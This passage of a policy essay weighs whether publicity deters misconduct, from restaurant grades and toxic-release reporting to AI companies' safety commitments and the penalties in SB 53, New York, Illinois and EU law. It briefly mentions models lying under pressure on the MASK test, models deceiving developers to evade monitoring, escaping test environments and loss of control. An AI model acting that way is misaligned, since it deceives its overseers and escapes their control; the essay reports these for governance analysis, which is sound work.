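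Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and scores. The revenue finding matters most here because it shows that diners used the grades. It is less certain how much cleaner Los Angeles kitchens became, since the hospital figures were a large part of the evidence that the higher scores reflected real improvement. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a more recent study carried out with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, also found that diners responded to hygiene information. Showing scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others, and restaurants that received a prominent warning were less likely to receive a second one.

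Even in Los Angeles, publicity did not work entirely alone. County inspectors produced the grades, and the county closed any restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row or had a severe problem such as an infestation.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

After a chemical accident killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, the US Congress passed a law in 1986 on chemical emergencies and the public's right to know about them. A little-noticed provision required manufacturers to report how many pounds of each listed chemical each factory released every year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports as the Toxics Release Inventory.

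In 1985 Congressman Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and industry representatives dismissed this as paranoia. The first figures from the Toxics Release Inventory put the amount at 2.7 billion pounds. Reported releases of all kinds then fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, with most of the decline in the first five years (Graham and Miller 2001, *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*). Journalists and campaigners published lists of the top polluters, and the executives who responded mainly wanted to get off the list before the next edition.

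Some companies reduced their releases only on paper. The law let them estimate their releases and choose the method. A factory could also reclassify its recycling as part of the production process, which it did not have to report. Graham and Miller cite a study of reported waste from 1991 to 1994 that attributed half of the reductions to such changes. Changes in method could also increase reported releases, as when a new estimating method raised some paper mills' reported methanol emissions tenfold. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) found that EPA's own air monitors did not always confirm the large drops that companies reported.

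Measuring releases by weight caused another problem. A pound of a mild irritant counted as much as a pound of a potent carcinogen, so a company could improve its rank without making anyone safer. In practice, reported releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16% between 1995 and 1999, compared with 7% for total releases, though releases of some individual carcinogens rose.

At least some of the reductions were real. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found that oil refineries had become substantially cleaner without switching to unlisted chemicals. But she doubted that publicity caused most of the improvement. Toxic emissions fell as refineries spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants, which the government regulated directly. Emissions relative to output were also lower in states with stricter rules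 on toxic releases, such as specific reduction targets.

Bui also challenged the idea that investors had punished polluters. Earlier studies had found that share prices fell when the EPA published the figures, but they treated each company's result as independent. All the companies' figures came out on the same day, so any other news that day could have moved their shares together. When Bui corrected for this, she found no significant effect for oil companies. Her earlier research with Christopher Mayer had also found no effect on house prices in Massachusetts.

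The public seems to have made little use of the inventory. ProPublica later investigated what looked like a hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland. The alarming figures were on the EPA's public website, but they had led to no public outcry or enforcement action. The figures turned out to be wrong, and apparently nobody had looked closely enough to notice.

Officials paid more attention. Fung and colleagues write that federal regulators had wanted stricter rules on toxic chemicals for over a decade but lacked reliable data. The early figures strengthened the case for the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which imposed new controls on toxic air emissions. Bui concluded that if the inventory did lead companies to clean up, it most likely did so through state and local governments that used the data. The companies that promised early cuts may therefore have feared new regulation as much as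 bad press.

### Naming companies for face-analysis errors

The third case comes closest to publicity alone. In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades tested commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. It named three suppliers, IBM, Microsoft and Face++, and reported that their products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products in *Actionable Auditing* to see what the publicity had achieved. All three companies had updated their software within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The researchers also tested software from two companies that the first audit had not named. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos, a smaller company.

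This is good evidence that naming companies mattered, but it does not prove that the named companies improved more than the others. The first audit did not test Amazon or Kairos, so nobody knows how much their software improved between the audits. However, the named companies did not simply start with much better products, since an error rate that fell by 30.4 points must have begun above 30%, about where Amazon's was at the second audit.

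Raji and Buolamwini got this result without a regulator. The companies sold their software to businesses that could switch to a rival, though the companies may also have acted out of embarrassment or because their engineers wanted to fix the problem. Accuracy was easy to ask for because a program that makes fewer mistakes is also a better product. An AI company that has skipped a safety test to save time has no such commercial reason to go back and run it.

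The products in both audits are no longer current. The second audit still matters because it showed that pressure on three suppliers had apparently not been enough to make two of their competitors fix the same fault.

### When publicity is enough

Publicity is most likely to change behaviour when users can compare organisations on a simple measure and switch to another one, and when the organisation depends on its users.

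| Disclosure | Simple, comparable measure? | Can the public switch? | Does the organisation depend on the public's choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Yes, a letter | Yes | Yes |
| Toxic releases | Partly: pounds, whatever the toxicity | Rarely: neighbours would have to move | Hardly |
| Face-analysis audits | Yes, an error rate | Yes, for business customers | Probably |
| Hospital report cards | No: doctors disputed the death rates | Rarely | Only a little |

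The hospital report cards failed on all three, although the stakes were much higher than in a restaurant. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. But patients often enter hospital without warning, and their insurance and location limit where they can go. Most relied on their doctors, friends and family. Hospitals with high death rates did not lose patients after several states published the figures.

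Disclosure can still work even if customers don't switch, as long as someone else can respond. American banks must publish data on their mortgage lending by race, sex, income and area. Campaigners use the data to put pressure on banks, and regulators consider it when a bank applies to merge with another. Banks have tended to improve their lending before they apply. Fung and colleagues rate this disclosure system highly effective, but it doesn't rely on publicity alone, because regulators can refuse a merger.

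The evidence therefore shows that disclosure can work without the threat of a fine, but not that it works when nobody can penalise the exposed party. Diners in Los Angeles could take their money elsewhere, so a restaurant that lost customers because of a C grade was penalised even though no official ordered it. Face analysis is the least certain case, because Raji and Buolamwini measured the companies' errors and not their sales, but those companies also had customers to lose.

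Diners also had a personal reason to care, since they might fall ill. Drivers seldom live beside the refinery that makes their petrol, and Bui notes that toxic releases usually don't affect how useful a company's product is to its customers. Many severe risks from AI resemble pollution in this respect. If a developer skipped testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, a business that buys its coding assistant is unlikely to be the main victim, and may be glad to have the product sooner. Safety rankings of AI companies can provide a simple measure, but they cannot give such a customer a reason to leave.

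## What followed when AI companies broke their own safety commitments?

Until 2026, most safety commitments by AI companies were voluntary. A company that broke one risked no fine, only embarrassment and the reactions of its customers, investors and staff.

The first large set of promises dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to let people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour and to report publicly on what the models could do. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model.

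### Half marks on the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by December 31, 2024, and gave a point for each indicator where they found evidence that the company had kept its promise. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

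A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. The companies had promised to protect their model weights but not to describe how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Some signatories hardly develop their own models. Other scores were generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many because they made no image or audio models.

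The promises companies made to the White House were worded so loosely that they were hard to break. Companies had promised bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, pointed out that a bounty could exclude many flaws in the models themselves and still arguably comply. Wang and colleagues had two people score each company using the same guide, and the scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgements. The White House also hadn't set up any way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

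### Did bad scores lead to better ones?

If publicity changes how AI companies behave, a company that scores poorly one year should score better later. Two rankings have run long enough to test this.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, from training data to how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

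Every company scored in both years disclosed something new, but publicity may not be the only reason for the rise, because the researchers also changed their method. In 2023 they collected public information themselves, and in 2024 they asked the companies to write reports, so much of the new information came in answer to direct questions.

The fall is also hard to interpret, because the 2025 edition used different indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But stricter criteria can hardly explain all of it. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), while Amazon lost only two points under the same criteria.

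Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably higher, and IBM scored 95. Business customers may demand more information than consumers do, although the index does not show that any customer asked for it.

The second ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence available by June 3, 2026:

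| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | – | F |

Only Meta improved, and four companies did worse. xAI had answered the institute's earlier surveys but not this one. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The grades show little sign of that impact, though they are judgements by an organisation that campaigns for strong action on AI risk. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models.

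### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to report the results publicly, and to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in the assessment.

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported the omission two weeks later. Google's head of product for Gemini had already said that the release was "experimental" and that the company had run safety tests. But according to TIME, Google had by then offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

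The model card appeared 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety. On April 28, Google added details of specific tests and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

On August 29, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name every outside tester. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, but told TIME that it had shared the model in dispute with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, only after releasing it.

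Google could defend its timing, because the Seoul text did not say how soon a report must follow a release. Even PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses the company of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks first. The campaigners had a stronger case on the promise to explain the role of governments, since Google had not done so even when reporters asked.

Google's documentation later improved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November, and in December Google DeepMind (2025) announced a wider partnership with the institute and publicly named three of its outside testers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent testing. The report covers a model that Google was withholding from the general public over safety concerns, according to AFP's *Google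 restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The letter may have contributed to these changes, but legal duties in California and the EU took effect over the same period, and no evidence separates their influence from the letter's.

The parliamentarians could not penalise Google themselves, and the British government had delayed its plans for an AI law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) still listed access to models, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop dangerous activity among the gaps in British regulation.

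### The Deep Think update

Google faced a second accusation in February 2026. In its safety framework, the company promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult scientific problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

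Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors and criticises AI companies' safety policies, asked Google for the new evaluations. Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further tests and found the model safe to launch.

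A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google said the new model's "upgraded core intelligence" had debuted in Deep Think the week before. That makes Google's first answer hard to accept, but it does not prove a breach, because Google had promised to evaluate the update and may have done so. The public could not check whether it had, and no penalty is known to have followed.

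### xAI's honesty threshold

The clearest breach was of a numerical limit in the safety framework xAI published in August 2025. The company said it would deploy a system only if the system's "dishonesty rate" on a test called MASK was below one in two. MASK uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model contradicts that belief.

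About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gave its dishonesty rate as 71.9%. Critics had only to compare two public documents to find the breach. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out the breach and noted that xAI had not directly acknowledged it.

In the model card, xAI justified the release by saying that it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so it saw no serious concern in the result. It also judged the model less capable than Grok 4 of helping with weapons or cyberattacks. But the threshold applied to "system deployment" with no exception for coding models, and xAI says in the same model card that the model can serve as a general chatbot. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control may be greater with a model that acts on a computer than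 with one that only talks.

The critics also thought the threshold itself was poor. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. Whether a company keeps its promise can therefore have little effect on the danger its models pose.

Later scores were closer to the limit. Grok 4 Fast had a rate of 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. The limit may have influenced xAI's training, or the company may have reported the more favourable mode. That December, xAI (2025) kept the same limit in the framework it wrote for California's law.

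Google and xAI accepted that they had made promises but denied that the promises covered the releases at issue. Google called one model experimental and said another was an old model in a new mode, while xAI said its model was only for coding. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", according to Nolan, and in 2026 it defended another release by calling its own framework's wording ambiguous. Some of these arguments may be right, but each company was interpreting its own promise, much as New York employers decided for themselves whether the city's hiring law covered their software. When a certificate authority makes this kind of argument, Mozilla decides whether to accept it.

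### Anthropic removes its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to apply specified safeguards or pause development if a model reached a certain level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped the commitment to pause if it could not meet the required standards, in version 3.0 of the policy. By then it had also written a separate, thinner document to comply with California's law.

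Anthropic did not breach its policy by revising it, since a company can normally revise a policy it adopted voluntarily. It would have broken its promise only by ignoring the old version while that version was still in force, so even an enforcer able to impose large fines would have had no violation to punish. People who had relied on the promise still lost something, whether they were customers, employees or legislators who thought companies could regulate themselves.

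Gallagher reports the reasons two people involved gave. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "enormous" pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

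The deterrence condition makes the competitive argument clearer, because the gain from breaking a promise to pause depends on what rivals do. Suppose pausing costs a company $1 billion if its competitors pause too, and $5 billion if they carry on and take its customers. An expected sanction of $2 billion would be enough to make the company pause in the first case but not in the second. Anthropic was in the second case and faced no formal sanction.

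The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have said they support a pause, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together under terms that everyone can verify.

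One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If every company may relax its rules when a competitor does, the least careful company effectively sets the standard for all of them. Critics had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Anthropic knew it had competitors when it promised to pause, and such a promise is useful only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage.

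Kaplan's argument is a good reason for rules that bind all developers. It explains much less about Google's conduct, since Google could have published the results of tests it had already run without stopping any development.

When a company changes its commitments quietly, outsiders may miss the change and lose the chance to object. Google revised its safety framework in April 2026 without a press release, though it had issued them for earlier versions, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which still judged the revision an improvement overall.

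### Did customers, investors or staff react?

There is no public evidence that any company lost a measurable number of customers over these episodes. Soon after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Gallagher noted reports that the company's revenue was approaching an annual rate of $20 billion. Some customers may have left in protest, but growth on that scale would have hidden it.

One large distributor, Microsoft, did respond to Grok Code Fast 1. On the model's page in its Azure cloud catalogue, *Grok Code Fast 1*, Microsoft warned that its evaluation had found the model less safe than others sold the same way. It required customers to use safety messages and a content filter with the model, and advised them to run their own tests. Microsoft kept selling the model, and it based the warning on its own evaluation, not on xAI's broken promise.

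Investors' reactions are even harder to detect. Anthropic and xAI were private companies at the time, so they had no daily share price. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has one, but Gemini is only one of its products, and other news can move the price, as Bui warned about polluters' shares.

No resignation or staff protest is publicly linked to the late Gemini documents, the Deep Think update or xAI's threshold. Google DeepMind staff have protested over other matters, and the Future of Life Institute mentions their dissent over military contracts. Objections to a broken safety commitment may stay inside a company. xAI lets employees anonymously report departures from its framework, but outsiders would not normally learn of these reports.

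## What penalties stand behind the new AI transparency laws?

Some of these promises became legally binding in 2026. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that ignores its own framework can now break the law. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that apply from 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026.

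### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on *large* frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must:

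- publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of model weights, and then comply with it;
- publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
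- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

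The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without authorisation, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

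A model could therefore escape its test environment and do $100 million of damage to another company's computers, and the developer would have to report it only if the model had also used deception of the fourth kind.

The public will learn little from the reports that companies do file. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will give the legislature and the governor only an anonymized annual summary. Customers and investors cannot react to an incident they never hear about, so any response depends on officials. The office must review each report, but the law sets out no next step.

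### Who can act under SB 53

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the framework. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a company that skips one promised test for three models may have committed one violation or three.

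The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but AGORA's text contains no civil penalty for failing to do so. Other laws may still apply, because SB 53 leaves existing duties and remedies in place.

California's Attorney General does not have to investigate an apparent violation, sue over it or explain a decision not to. The British minister who could seek injunctions over missing slavery statements had the same freedom, and no injunction followed. The Attorney General has a large legal staff and has to win elections, which makes inaction less likely, but the office also has many other laws to enforce.

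SB 53 gives companies only a narrow good-faith defense. A statement made in good faith does not violate the ban on misleading statements if it was reasonable in the circumstances, but this exception does not cover the duty to follow the framework. A developer that sincerely misreads its own framework can therefore still be liable. A company that responds to an accusation by claiming, without a reasonable basis, that it complies may commit a second violation.

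Employees can sue only if a developer punishes them for certain disclosures. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the developer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. This protection does not cover an employee who goes to a journalist or a campaign group.

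An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to stop it and can recover reasonable legal fees. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove, to the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report. An order protecting the employee stays in force during an appeal.

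Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update whoever made a report every month, and tell their directors about the reports at least every quarter. This may help the Attorney General learn about skipped tests, which leave no trace outside the company. But an engineer who notices a skipped test while working on something else may not be a covered employee, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

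### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York had also passed an audit requirement, but legislators dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

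Illinois kept one. Its governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, calls the audit requirement the first of its kind in the United States. The three laws otherwise share most of their definitions and duties:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
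| Must follow own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
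| Who can sue for it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes, with a right to sue | None | Yes, without California's right to sue |

New York's law, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, better equips its enforcers. The new office can write detailed rules and consider further reporting requirements. The companies it supervises pay its costs, so it won't have the excuse given by the city department that enforces the hiring-software law, which said it had received no new resources.

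A large developer must also give the office a statement identifying itself and its main owners before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Outsiders can then compare the list with the models on sale, which should prevent some of the confusion about coverage that weakened the city's hiring law.

No company may operate without the statement, so on paper the requirement resembles a licence. But the specific penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The office can impose it after a hearing, without going to court. Illinois has copied the arrangement and the amount.

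The Illinois audit addresses a weakness that the law firm Akerman identified in the other two laws, which lack a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including documents that the company published only in redacted form. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

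The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied and describes any material deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with suitable redactions and send the same version to the Attorney General. A skipped test could then appear in a signed public document, making it harder for officials to say they had no evidence. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the redactions may cover the most important passages.

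Illinois pays any penalties into a fund of the Attorney General's office, so the office gains a little when it wins a case. The law's whistleblower rules look weaker than California's. The civil penalty does not cover retaliation, and the law creates no private right to sue, so an employee would probably have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act.

Congress could still override all three laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, says the federal government has actively opposed state rules for frontier AI. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks. WSGR Data Advisor wrote in July that nobody in the federal government had challenged the California or New York law, but that the audit might make Illinois's law more open to challenge.

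### The accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, which had questioned Google about Deep Think, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

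OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. OpenAI's interpretation also makes the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to evaluate.

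In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet its legal duties. OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also promises to give each risk a tier from one to three, with safeguards attached to each tier.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project found OpenAI had published no tiers for the June preview of GPT-5.6, the full version in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The group alleged at least three violations of SB 53 during the year.

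OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework instead, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. This is a reasonable answer for cyber risk, since the company had rated Astra "critical", its highest level, and published the rating. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment for loss of control.

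SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise, by the time it releases a model, the results of the assessments it carried out under its framework. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems not to have followed its framework. If it assigned them privately, the dispute is over whether its published summaries were complete. The law does not specifically mention tiers, so OpenAI could argue that it reported the substance under other headings. That argument is hard to make for loss of control unless the published reports contain an equivalent assessment.

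A campaign group made these accusations, and no court or regulator has publicly ruled on them. Anyone can check whether a tier appears in a document, but only the Attorney General can ask a court to decide whether its absence is a violation. About two weeks after the September complaint, the California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. The office sued OpenAI in November over attacks by the company's AI agents, but the cover of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

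### When a company writes its own legal duties

OpenAI exposed itself to the September complaint by making a specific promise. A vaguer framework would have given the Midas Project less to compare with the published reports. SB 53 requires companies to cover ten subjects but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them, so a precise promise adds much more to a company's legal risk than a vague one.

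Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but kept its most detailed promises in a voluntary policy. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from that policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which then still contained its commitment to pause. Gallagher describes the framework as significantly thinner and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

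A company may reasonably want two documents so that it can set itself ambitious goals without risking a penalty each time it misses one. If every voluntary promise became a legal duty, companies would make fewer of them. But a law that enforces only the thinner document does little to make the company follow its better, voluntary policy. SB 53 still bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, so Anthropic cannot lawfully claim to follow its voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it.

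Companies can also rewrite the legal document. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. This makes companies somewhat accountable, but no official can reject a poor justification or order a company to restore the old rule.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, defends this flexibility. According to Gallagher, Ball believes that technologists should take the lead because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53's prescribing so little is arguably a strength. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

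Ball's argument is strongest for technical details. The dishonesty limit in xAI's framework relied on a test that critics thought had little to do with catastrophic risk, and if a legislature had written that test into law, replacing it might have taken years. But the limit also shows the value of a precise rule. xAI repeated the limit in its California framework, so if the company deploys a system that exceeds it, anyone who reads the model card can identify the violation.

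Gallagher accepts that politicians probably should not write technical standards and suggests a model from accounting. An expert non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for American companies' accounts, and a federal regulator oversees it. An AI equivalent could update its tests without waiting for a new law, and companies could not lower the standard by themselves. But it would need experts who do not depend on the companies, and they may be hard to find.

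Until such a body exists, the Illinois audit will compare each company with its own framework. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its thin framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow. The audit can show that a company broke its commitments, but it does not address commitments that were too weak to begin with.

### What the European Commission can do

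The EU AI Act relies less on companies' own promises, so a company can follow its own safety framework and still break the law. Since August 2025 the Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

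A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can meet the duties. Gallagher notes that companies that sign it must publish and follow safety frameworks, much as the American laws require. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

The Commission alone enforces these duties, through its AI Office. It gained the following powers on August 2, 2026:

1. *Request information.* The Commission can ask a provider for its documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must give a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.
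2. *Evaluate the model.* If the answers are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model and even to its source code.
3. *Demand changes.* The Commission can ask the provider to comply with the Act or, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk.
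4. *Restrict the model.* It can ask the provider to limit the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
5. *Impose a fine.* The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

The Act calls the third and fourth steps requests, but they are closer to orders in practice because a provider that refuses can be fined. A provider can face the same fines for giving false answers or refusing access to a model. A company that hides a skipped test can therefore be punished for hiding it, even if investigators never establish what the test would have found.

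SB 53 gives no official a comparable right to test a model. The EU's powers could settle many disputes that outsiders can't. For example, the Midas Project couldn't require Google to say whether it ran the promised evaluations of Deep Think, but the AI Office can require such an answer in the EU.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, 2026, 22 days after the powers took effect. The American FDA was slower to act on missing trial results, sending its first formal notice more than three years after the first reports fell due. But a fine within the first few months would be surprising, because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The provider can then challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

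The Act allows the Commission to use these powers but seldom requires it to. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can lodge a formal complaint against its provider, but ordinary users have no equivalent right. Evaluations require people who know how to test the most advanced models, and AI companies compete to hire the same people.

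### What the penalties cost a company

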